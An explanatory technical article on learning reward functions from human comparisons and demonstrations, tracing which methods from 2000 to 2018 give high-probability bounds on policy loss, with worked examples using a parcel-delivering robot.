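# Learning rewards from human preferences, and the performance guarantees these methods lacked

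## Rewards, comparisons and what a performance guarantee says

Preference-based reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods for tasks whose goal is hard to write as a formula. People compare examples of behaviour, and an algorithm uses their choices to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each piece of behaviour. Another algorithm then searches for behaviour with a high total reward. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. Related methods learn from demonstrations, in which a person carries out the task.

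Researchers have long complained that methods that learn rewards from human preferences give no high-probability guarantee of how well the trained system performs. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) objected that deep-learning methods that learn from demonstrations typically return a single estimate of the reward, which makes it impossible to analyze uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint about Safe RLHF, which limits harmful responses during training but gives no probability that the finished model will stay within the limit. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how we define a guarantee.

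### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot at a door has to deliver a parcel to a desk across the room. It can walk five steps over dry floor, or take a shortcut of three steps, two of them onto wet tiles. It can also stay at the door, which ends the task at once. The robot's position is the state and each move is an action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Always taking the dry route is one policy, and tossing a coin to choose between the two routes is another. For a language model, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model is the policy.

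The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The robot example sets this factor to 1. Suppose the robot's owner values a delivery at 10 and subtracts 1 for each step and a further 1.5 for each wet tile. The dry route then has a return of 10 − 5 = 5, the wet route 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, and staying put 0. The owner's values for the delivery, steps and wet tiles make up the true reward, which the owner has in mind but the robot cannot observe.

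A policy's loss is the best policy's expected return minus its own, both under the true reward. The loss is 1 for always taking the wet route, 0.5 for the coin toss and 5 for staying at the door.

The owner's reward is linear, which means it is a weighted sum of features. The features here are deliveries, steps and wet tiles, and their weights are w = (10, −1, −1.5). Adding up the features along a route gives its feature counts μ, which are (1, 5, 0) for the dry route and (1, 3, 2) for the wet one. The return is the product w·μ. Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that linearity restricts the reward less than it may seem to, because the features themselves can be complicated functions of the state. In a language model, they usually come from the last layers of the network. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement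 Learning from Human Feedback*, give the number of features as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

### From choices to a reward

The owner never states her weights. She watches two trajectories, A and B, and says which she prefers. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two options have equal returns, a person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. With a gap of 1, as between the dry and wet routes, the chance of preferring the better option is 73%. It rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and to 99.3% for the gap of 5 between the dry route and staying put. Under this model, people make mistakes more often when the returns are close.

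The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, until no options are left. At each stage, the probability of picking an option is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of the rewards of all remaining options. For the robot, the dry route comes first with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴ + e⁰), or about 0.727. The wet route then beats staying put with probability about 0.982, so the full ranking "dry, wet, stay" has probability about 0.71. With two options, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

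Most methods infer a reward from choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. If the owner compares the two routes 100 times and picks the dry one 73 times, the best-fitting gap in return is ln(73/27), or about 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. Liu and colleagues explain that with a linear reward, this calculation is a logistic regression on differences between feature counts.

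The difference between the two routes is (0, 2, −2). Both deliver the parcel, so the delivery weight cancels out, and no number of comparisons between these routes can reveal it. The comparisons determine only how much worse a wet tile is than a step.

Adding a constant, such as 100, to the reward of every response to a prompt also leaves the gaps between rewards, and therefore the preferences, unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats such a constant as "background" reward that has no effect on an agent's decisions. That holds when all trajectories are the same length, but a constant added to each step can change the best policy when lengths vary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches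 a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but each step now has a reward of +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. Comparisons between clips of unequal length would expose the difference.

A learner can infer how much better one outcome is than another only because people make errors. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because its average reward is 0.5. If the 11 were a 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. A person who never errs ranks the three outcomes identically in both versions, so the learner cannot tell from her choices which action is better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts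 and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, with unlimited data, choices with Bradley–Terry noise carry more information about the reward than noiseless ones, because the frequency of errors reveals the distance between options. They add that the result depends heavily on the noise having exactly that form.

### Fitting a reward, then a policy

The usual recipe has two stages. The developer fits a reward function to the comparisons, and then runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the policy to earn as much of the fitted reward as it can. For language models the second stage normally includes a penalty. In the version that Liu and colleagues give, training maximises

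expected learned reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of an earlier model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it the policy may drift to responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Guarantees are lost between the two stages because the stages consider different trajectories. The first stage fits a reward to predict choices between the trajectories in the data, while the second searches among all the trajectories the policy could produce. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies. In the robot example, the weights (−10, −1, −1.5) predict the owner's choices between the two routes exactly as well as her true weights do. But they penalize a delivery so heavily that the second stage picks the policy of staying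 at the door. That policy has a loss of 5, the largest of the three options, even though the learned weights predict the owner's choices perfectly.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced the same failure in simulated robots. They wrote down a true reward for each of three tasks, used it to label pairs of trajectories, and trained a reward model on 52,326 such pairs. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

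| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning had succeeded in optimising the learned reward. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing policy a score of 45.0 and the good policy 3.4, while their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward favoured a small signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a small absolute distance. The optimised policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they exhibit the problem, so the results establish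 that a very bad policy can occur despite high test accuracy, but they don't measure how often it does.

Accuracy can also mislead because it depends only on how a reward model ranks two responses. A model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly equal rewards to the responses a policy is likely to produce, which leaves training with a weak signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a fixed gain in true reward. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the learned reward, so a thousandfold fall in variance makes it ten times longer. The paper also shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. That comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. It also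 concerns speed, so it bears on policy loss only when training stops after a limited time, as it always does in practice.

### Reading "with probability at least 1−δ"

A high-probability guarantee has the form "with probability at least 1−δ, the policy loss is at most ε". Even with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this can mean several different things, depending on how the other terms are defined.

The meaning of the 95% depends on what is treated as random. In one reading, the true reward is fixed and the data are random. If people repeated their comparisons many times and the algorithm ran on each new batch, the loss would exceed 0.1 in at most 5% of the batches. In another reading, the data are fixed and the true reward is uncertain. Given the comparisons people made, there is a 95% probability that the loss is at most 0.1. The calculation can also add randomness, for instance when it approximates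 a distribution by sampling from it.

A guarantee also depends on whether the loss is measured with the true reward or a learned substitute, and on that reward's scale. Doubling every reward doubles every loss without changing the best policy, so ε has no meaning until the scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. The parcel owner's weights sum to 12.5 in absolute value, so rescaling them reduces the wet route's loss from 1 to 0.08, which is below a threshold of 0.1.

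Every such guarantee also rests on assumptions about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices depend on the rewards inside a clip, which Knox and colleagues question. For example, suppose two clips each have two steps with a reward of −1 per step, but one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the model predicts an even split, though most viewers would surely prefer the clip that heads towards the goal. Knox and colleagues collected choices from people and found that a model based on regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions, predicted them better than one based on return. If the model of choice is wrong, a bound derived from it can fail at any value of δ.

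Even when a theorem proves that a bound ε exists, a user may be unable to compute it because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

### Four kinds of result

Some results guarantee performance only if unknown quantities meet a condition. Brown and Niekum restate the classic example, from 2004 work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from observed behaviour. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1, and the policy's feature counts lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then the policy's return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most ε. When the demonstrator is optimal, that shortfall is the policy loss. The implication is certain and contains no δ. But checking the condition requires the demonstrator's true expected feature counts, which the user can only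 estimate from a handful of demonstrations. The bound can also be loose. If the demonstrator takes the dry route and the robot takes the wet one, the distance is 2.83, but the actual loss is 0.08.

A posterior quantile relies on probabilities assigned to possible reward functions. The user multiplies a prior distribution over reward functions by the likelihood of the observed choices and normalizes the result to get the posterior. Each reward function in the posterior implies a loss for the policy. Suppose the wet route has a loss of 0 under 70% of the posterior, 1 under another 26%, and 4 under the remaining 4%. The 95% value at risk, the smallest loss that at least 95% of the posterior does not exceed, is then 1. A major advantage of this figure is that the user can compute it without knowing the true reward. A method that returns only one reward function, such as T-REX, which learns from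 ranked demonstrations, provides no distribution from which to take a quantile. However, the figure depends on the prior. If the prior treats the three weights as independent, comparisons between the two routes do not change the belief about the delivery weight, so any bound for the policy of staying at the door depends on a belief that the data have not tested.

Sample-size bounds put the probability on the data and describe how the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove bounds of the form

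C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

for n comparisons and a linear reward with d known features. Four times the data halves the error. If C were 1, then d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05 would call for about 410,000 comparisons to bring the bound down to 0.1, and raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% would add only about 400 more. Confidence is cheap here; features are expensive. For the maximum likelihood estimate, however, the formula bounds the error in the weights, and only along directions that the comparisons test. The robot's delivery weight could be wrong by 20 and add nothing to it. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the estimate converges in this sense while the policy that maximises the fitted reward keeps an expected loss of at least 0.1, however large n grows. Their bound on policy loss is for a more cautious policy and assumes coverage, meaning that the comparisons are informative enough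 about the relevant behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, has the same limitation in general terms: outside the coverage of the data, comparisons leave the reward underdetermined.

A user can test a finished policy on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to train it. Chittepu and colleagues split their prompts into two sets, train a candidate model with one, and use the other to compute an upper confidence limit on the candidate's average cost, a score for harmfulness. The algorithm returns the model if the limit is zero or below, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. If the average cost on 400 test prompts is −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% upper limit is about −0.03 and the model passes. With the same average and standard deviation on 100 prompts, the limit is about +0.05 and the model fails. The user can compute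 everything in this test without a theory of how the training worked. The test does not compare the model with the best possible policy, so passing it does not bound policy loss. The cost also comes from a model fitted to people's comparisons by the Bradley–Terry formula, so a response can pass with a low score and still do harm that the cost model does not detect.

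## 2000 to 2008: rewards inferred from demonstrations and the first sample bounds

Early work on learning rewards relied on demonstrations rather than comparisons. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a central difficulty they called degeneracy: many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which is always a possible answer because all policies are optimal under it (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*).

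Suppose the owner of the parcel robot demonstrates the dry route. This route is optimal under any weights that give a wet tile no more than a step and give the dry route a return of at least zero. The owner's true weights for deliveries, steps and wet tiles, (10, −1, −1.5), meet both conditions, but so do (0, 0, 0), (6, −1, −100) and (0, 1, 0), the last of which rewards walking and gives nothing for a delivery. The differences between these weights matter once the task changes. If a locked door later blocks the dry route, a robot with the weights (6, −1, −100) stays where it is, although the owner values a delivery by the wet route at 4.

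Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a demonstrated policy when the number of states is finite. Label the demonstrator's action in each state a₁. Her policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the demonstrator's expected return from each state. The inequality therefore means that her action leads, on average, to next states at least as good as those that any other action leads to. The current state's reward drops out of the comparison because it is the same for every action, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, takes from the Bellman equations.

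More demonstrations of the same task are not enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

Ng and Russell chose, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the demonstrated policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. They also preferred small rewards, and they used linear programming to search efficiently. But a wide separation is no evidence that a reward is the true one. If each of the robot's weights can range from −1 to 1, the weights (1, 1, −1) separate the dry route from the other two policies as widely as possible. These weights reward the robot for every step, so if it were given a new dry route of 20 steps, it would take that route and get a true return of −10 when it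 could have had 5.

### Matching the demonstrator's feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under her true reward, whatever it is, without trying to recover that reward. They assumed a linear reward w\*·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the k known features of state s, each between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights w\* sum to at most 1. They also assumed that the learner can compute the best policy for any given reward, but not that the demonstrator is optimal.

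If a policy's feature counts μ lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E, the two returns differ by at most ε:

|w\*·μ − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The argument works for every permitted w\*, so the learner does not have to identify the true reward.

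The remaining task is to find a policy with matching feature counts. Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms for this, and the simpler, the projection algorithm, works as follows:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature counts and call them m̄.
2. Set the reward weights to w = μ_E − m̄, and stop if the length of w is at most ε.
3. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ and compute its feature counts.
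4. Draw a line from m̄ to these new feature counts, move m̄ to the point on it closest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

The final m̄ is a weighted average of the feature counts of the policies the learner found. The learner achieves this average by picking one of those policies at random at the start of each run, with probabilities equal to the weights, and following it to the end.

Suppose the robot's owner takes the dry route on 70% of her trips and the wet route on the rest, so that μ_E = (1, 4.4, 0.6). The algorithm starts with the policy of staying at the door, whose feature counts are all zero, at a distance of 4.55 from hers. The first reward weights are therefore (1, 4.4, 0.6), and the best policy for them is the dry route. Projecting her feature counts onto the line through those of the two policies reduces the distance to 0.61. The next weights are about (0.12, −0.02, 0.60), for which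 the wet route is best, and a second projection reduces the distance to 0.34. The learner now takes the dry route 70% of the time, takes the wet route 21% of the time and stays at the door for the other 9%. Its true return is 4.34, against the owner's 4.7, and further rounds narrow the gap. Both sets of weights reward the robot for stepping on wet tiles, even though the owner dislikes this, because the weights only steer the search towards her feature counts.

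Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

### How many demonstrations are enough

In practice the learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy's return is at most ε below the demonstrator's if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements from a known range is likely to differ from its true value. For one feature count, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the chance of an error above τ is at most 2exp(−2τ²m). Summing over all k features, the chance that any of them has an error above τ is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m). Abbeel and Ng set τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k), so that if no error exceeds τ, the estimate is within a distance ε/2 of μ_E. The projection algorithm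 brings the policy's feature counts within ε/2 of the estimate, and therefore within ε of μ_E.

This is a full high-probability guarantee, where the randomness comes from the demonstrations. The user can calculate m in advance because every quantity in the formula is known.

The number of demonstrations required is large, however. Abbeel and Ng ran an experiment on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, so returns could not exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100. The formula requires about 402,000 demonstrations to guarantee a return within 5 of the demonstrator's with 95% confidence. In the experiment, the algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations.

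Their driving experiment used even less data. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated each style from that single recording. One style, "nasty", meant hitting as many cars as possible. In that style, the average collision feature was 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the learned policy. Abbeel and Ng judged all five imitations successful, but they could not measure any loss because nobody had specified a true reward. They also chose each final policy by inspection. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on little data, but it does not test the theorem. Because the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, a policy that learned from the nasty driver can satisfy it by driving just as badly.

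### Beating the demonstrator with known signs

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire objected to exactly this. A learner that matches feature counts does almost as well as the demonstrator, but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), recast the problem as a game between the learner, who picks a policy, and an opponent, who picks the reward weights that make the policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

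v\* = max over policies, min over weights, of (w·μ − w·μ_E)

The opponent's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The user has defined every feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal, and this restriction encodes that side information. For the parcel robot, the features become deliveries, steps avoided and wet tiles avoided.

The value v\* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator. v\* can also be positive. Suppose the owner carelessly drops one parcel in ten, and averages six steps and one wet tile per trip. The dry route delivers 0.1 more parcels per trip, with one step and one wet tile fewer. The opponent does best to put all the weight on deliveries, where the improvement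 is smallest, so v\* = 0.1. Under the owner's true weights, rescaled to sum to 1, the improvement is 0.28. In the original units, the dry route earns 5, while the owner earns 1.5, as would a learner that matched her feature counts.

To find such a policy, Syed and Schapire used a multiplicative-weights algorithm. The weights start out equal. In each round the learner computes the best policy for the current weights, and the algorithm then shifts weight away from features on which this policy compares well with the demonstrator and towards those on which it compares badly. The final policy picks one of the rounds' policies at random. With probability at least 1−δ, its return is at least the demonstrator's plus v\* − ε, provided that

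m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

and the algorithm runs for enough rounds, a number that grows only with log k. If the features describe the reward exactly and the learner makes no computational errors, ε′ is ε/3.

Syed and Schapire's bound drops the factor k in front of Abbeel and Ng's formula. When the weights sum to 1, an error in the feature counts can change the return by no more than the largest error in any single feature, so the analysis doesn't need to control the combined distance. The new bound also divides ε by 3, which multiplies the number of demonstrations by 9, so it is smaller only when there are more than nine features. With the 64 features of the grid example, and the same ε and δ, it requires about 56,500 demonstrations instead of 402,000. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believed that their sample-size analysis also applied to the projection algorithm.

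Their theorem also shows how choosing the wrong features weakens the guarantee. Any gap between the true reward and the best weighted sum of features reduces ε′, and the factor 1/(1−γ) magnifies the reduction. In the grid example, a gap of 0.01 per state raises the number of demonstrations required from 56,500 to about 157,000. With a gap of 0.025, the theorem gives no guarantee at ε = 5, however many demonstrations there are.

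Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator, with features that marked speed as good, and both collisions and leaving the road as bad.

| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
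| Slow, aims for cars and grass | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner trained on the terrible driver's demonstrations got the same figures as the learner trained without any. Its improvement over the demonstrator came from the signs of the features, which the researchers had supplied. A user who does not know a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature forces v\* to zero, and the learner goes back to imitation. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) listed the reliance on hand-crafted features with known signs among the limitations of this approach, and used rankings to reduce the ambiguity of the reward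 instead.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept the ambiguity and described it with a probability distribution. They needed a formula for how likely a demonstrator is to take an action if her reward is R. They used a softmax, which in the form that Brown and Niekum give is

P(a in state s | R) = exp(αQ\*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s, b, R))

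where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q\*(s, a, R) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At α = 0 she acts at random, and as α grows she almost always picks the best action. If the robot's owner chooses between routes only at the door, she takes the dry route with probability 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.95 at α = 3.

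The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the demonstrated actions, and combining it with a prior gives a posterior over rewards. The all-zero reward is no longer a problem, because it makes each of the three options equally likely. After ten demonstrations of the dry route at α = 1, the likelihood of the true weights is about 2,400 times that of the all-zero reward. But the weights (0, 1, 0), which reward only walking, give the dry route a probability of 0.88, and after the same ten demonstrations their likelihood is about six times that of the true weights. Only the prior, or demonstrations of a different task, could count against them. Ramachandran and Amir suggested priors for different circumstances, such as a Laplace distribution when most states have negligible rewards. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm, which had seemed to use a rule of thumb to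 choose among rewards, gives the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known.

Like the Bradley–Terry model, the softmax is an assumption about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex.

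The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it with a Markov chain. The chain starts at some reward function, proposes a neighbouring one, and moves there with a probability that depends on the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Computing that ratio requires Q\* for the proposed reward, and Q\* depends on what the optimal policy would do from then on, so the algorithm must find the optimal policy for every proposal. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation by keeping the previous optimal policy. For a fixed policy, action values are linear in the rewards, so the algorithm can quickly check whether the old policy is still optimal and, if not, usually repair it in a few steps. This works well for a small grid, but drawing thousands of samples is impractical in a task where finding one good policy takes hours of training.

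Given the samples, Ramachandran and Amir recommended the optimal policy for the average reward, and proved that it minimises the expected policy loss over the posterior. A policy with a low expected loss can still carry a large risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the weight of a wet tile is −0.5 and a 10% chance that it is −5, with the other weights known. The average weight is −0.95, under which the wet route earns 5.1 and the dry route 5, so the robot takes the wet route. The wet route's expected loss is 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the dry route, but its 95% value at risk is 8, compared with 1 for the dry route. The posterior contains the information needed to detect this risk, but the 2007 method used it only to compute averages.

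### Maximum entropy and the guarantee it inherits

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching and addressed another ambiguity, which is that many policies can have the same feature counts. They chose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature counts. This distribution makes some paths more likely than others only as far as the matching requires. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Given any two paths, the probability of taking one rather than the other therefore follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

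The model compares whole paths, while the Bayesian softmax compares single actions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A softmax over actions splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the third path gets one half and the two that share a first step get one quarter each.

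Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 test trips, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.3% for the softmax over actions and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. These figures measure how well the model predicts drivers' routes, but they don't bound policy loss. For performance, Ziebart and colleagues relied on Abbeel and Ng's argument. The feature counts match at the best-fitting weights, so the learner's expected return equals the demonstrator's under any linear reward. Hoeffding's inequality again limits the error from a finite number of demonstrations.

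High-probability guarantees for learned policies have therefore existed since 2004, so the complaint that reward learning lacks them is too broad. But these guarantees compare the policy with the demonstrator, so they limit policy loss only to the extent that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They also assume a linear reward with features chosen in advance, which excludes neural networks that learn their own features. And Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each feature count, so the bound requires as many demonstrations from a driver who does the same thing every time as from an erratic one. Brown and Niekum later judged these bounds too loose to be useful.

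## 2018: a confidence bound on policy loss when the reward is unknown

The sample-size bounds of 2004 and 2007 have to hold for every reward the features can express, including rewards that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Brown and Niekum, in work released in 2017 and published in 2018, gave up that generality for a bound that a user can compute from one or two demonstrations. They took the posterior over rewards from Bayesian IRL and based the bound on its bad cases instead of its average. The bound applies to any policy, including a hand-written one, and compares it with the best possible policy rather than with the demonstrator. They give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on its loss is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations before it starts work.

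### From sampled rewards to a bound

The user supplies a model of the task without its reward, some demonstrations and the policy to evaluate. The user also sets three numbers: the quantile level α, the error rate δ, and c, the confidence in the demonstrator's skill that Ramachandran and Amir's softmax calls α. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, each with weights whose absolute values sum to 1.
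2. For each sampled reward, compute the best policy's expected return minus the evaluated policy's.
3. Sort these N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the loss in position k, where

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability 1−δ, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 samples with α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, which rounds up to 961.

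The 950th loss is the natural estimate of the 95% value at risk, but it may be too low by chance. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the true value at risk, so the number that fall below it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.9. Moving 1.645 standard deviations up the ranking gives a loss that is at least the true value at risk with about 95% probability.

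This argument requires independent samples, but successive samples from a Markov chain resemble each other. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran the chain for 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th step after that. This left 495 samples, so the bound for α = 0.95 is the 478th smallest loss, and the bound for α = 0.99 is the 494th, or second largest.

### A worst-case bound for comparison

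Brown and Niekum also derived a simpler bound to serve as a baseline. Let d be the demonstrator's feature counts minus the evaluated policy's. If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy loss is w·d, and

w·d ≤ Σ|wᵢ||dᵢ| ≤ max|dᵢ| × Σ|wᵢ| = max|dᵢ|

The loss is therefore at most the largest difference in any single feature count. A reward that puts all its weight on that feature reaches this bound, so no smaller bound holds for every reward. Abbeel and Ng's bound, the length of d, is at least as large.

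When the parcel robot's owner demonstrates the dry route and the robot takes the wet one, d is (0, 2, −2). The worst-case bound is 2, Abbeel and Ng's bound is 2.83, and the true loss is 0.08. The loss would be 2 if, for example, the reward were positive for each step and zero for a delivery. The baseline also cannot use partial demonstrations.

### Two hundred grids and a highway

The main test used 200 random worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. For each world, Brown and Niekum drew a true reward at random, computed the optimal policy and used it to generate 100-step demonstrations. They then bounded the loss of a policy that the projection algorithm learned from those demonstrations. For comparison, they inverted Syed and Schapire's sample-size formula to give a loss for a fixed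 number of demonstrations.

| Bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Average share of worlds where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.95 | 0.937 | 0.253 | 0.133 | 0.98 |
| VaR, α = 0.99 | 1.143 | 0.294 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| Inverted Syed–Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |

No policy in these worlds can have a loss above 10, because exactly one terrain type is active at each step and the discounted steps add up to 10. The inverted bound is therefore uninformative even after nine demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculated that lowering it to 0.937 would take 23,146 demonstrations. With their stated settings, their printed formula gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration and 0.937 for about 11,800. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but correcting them would not change the conclusion.

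The VaR bound is much smaller partly because it uses more of the information in each demonstration. The Hoeffding argument treats a whole trajectory as one measurement of the feature counts. Bayesian IRL treats each action as a choice over the alternatives, so a 100-step trajectory can supply up to 100 pieces of evidence about the reward. The rest of the difference comes from assuming a prior and a model of how the demonstrator chooses, which Syed and Schapire's bound does not require.

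The grid test suited those assumptions well because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, and their demonstrator was optimal. A correct 95% quantile should then exceed the true loss in about 95% of worlds, so the 98% in the table is good evidence that the calculation works. It is little evidence that the bound would hold for a person whose preferences are improbable under the prior. The VaR bounds after nine demonstrations also held in more than 95% of worlds for poor policies, which Brown and Niekum made by taking an optimal policy and worsening its action in 64 of the 81 cells.

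The driving experiment tested whether the bound could rank policies correctly. Brown and Niekum gave the algorithm one 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random while avoiding collisions and the grass. They then computed bounds for three policies and averaged them over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature-count bound | VaR bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
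| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, aims for cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

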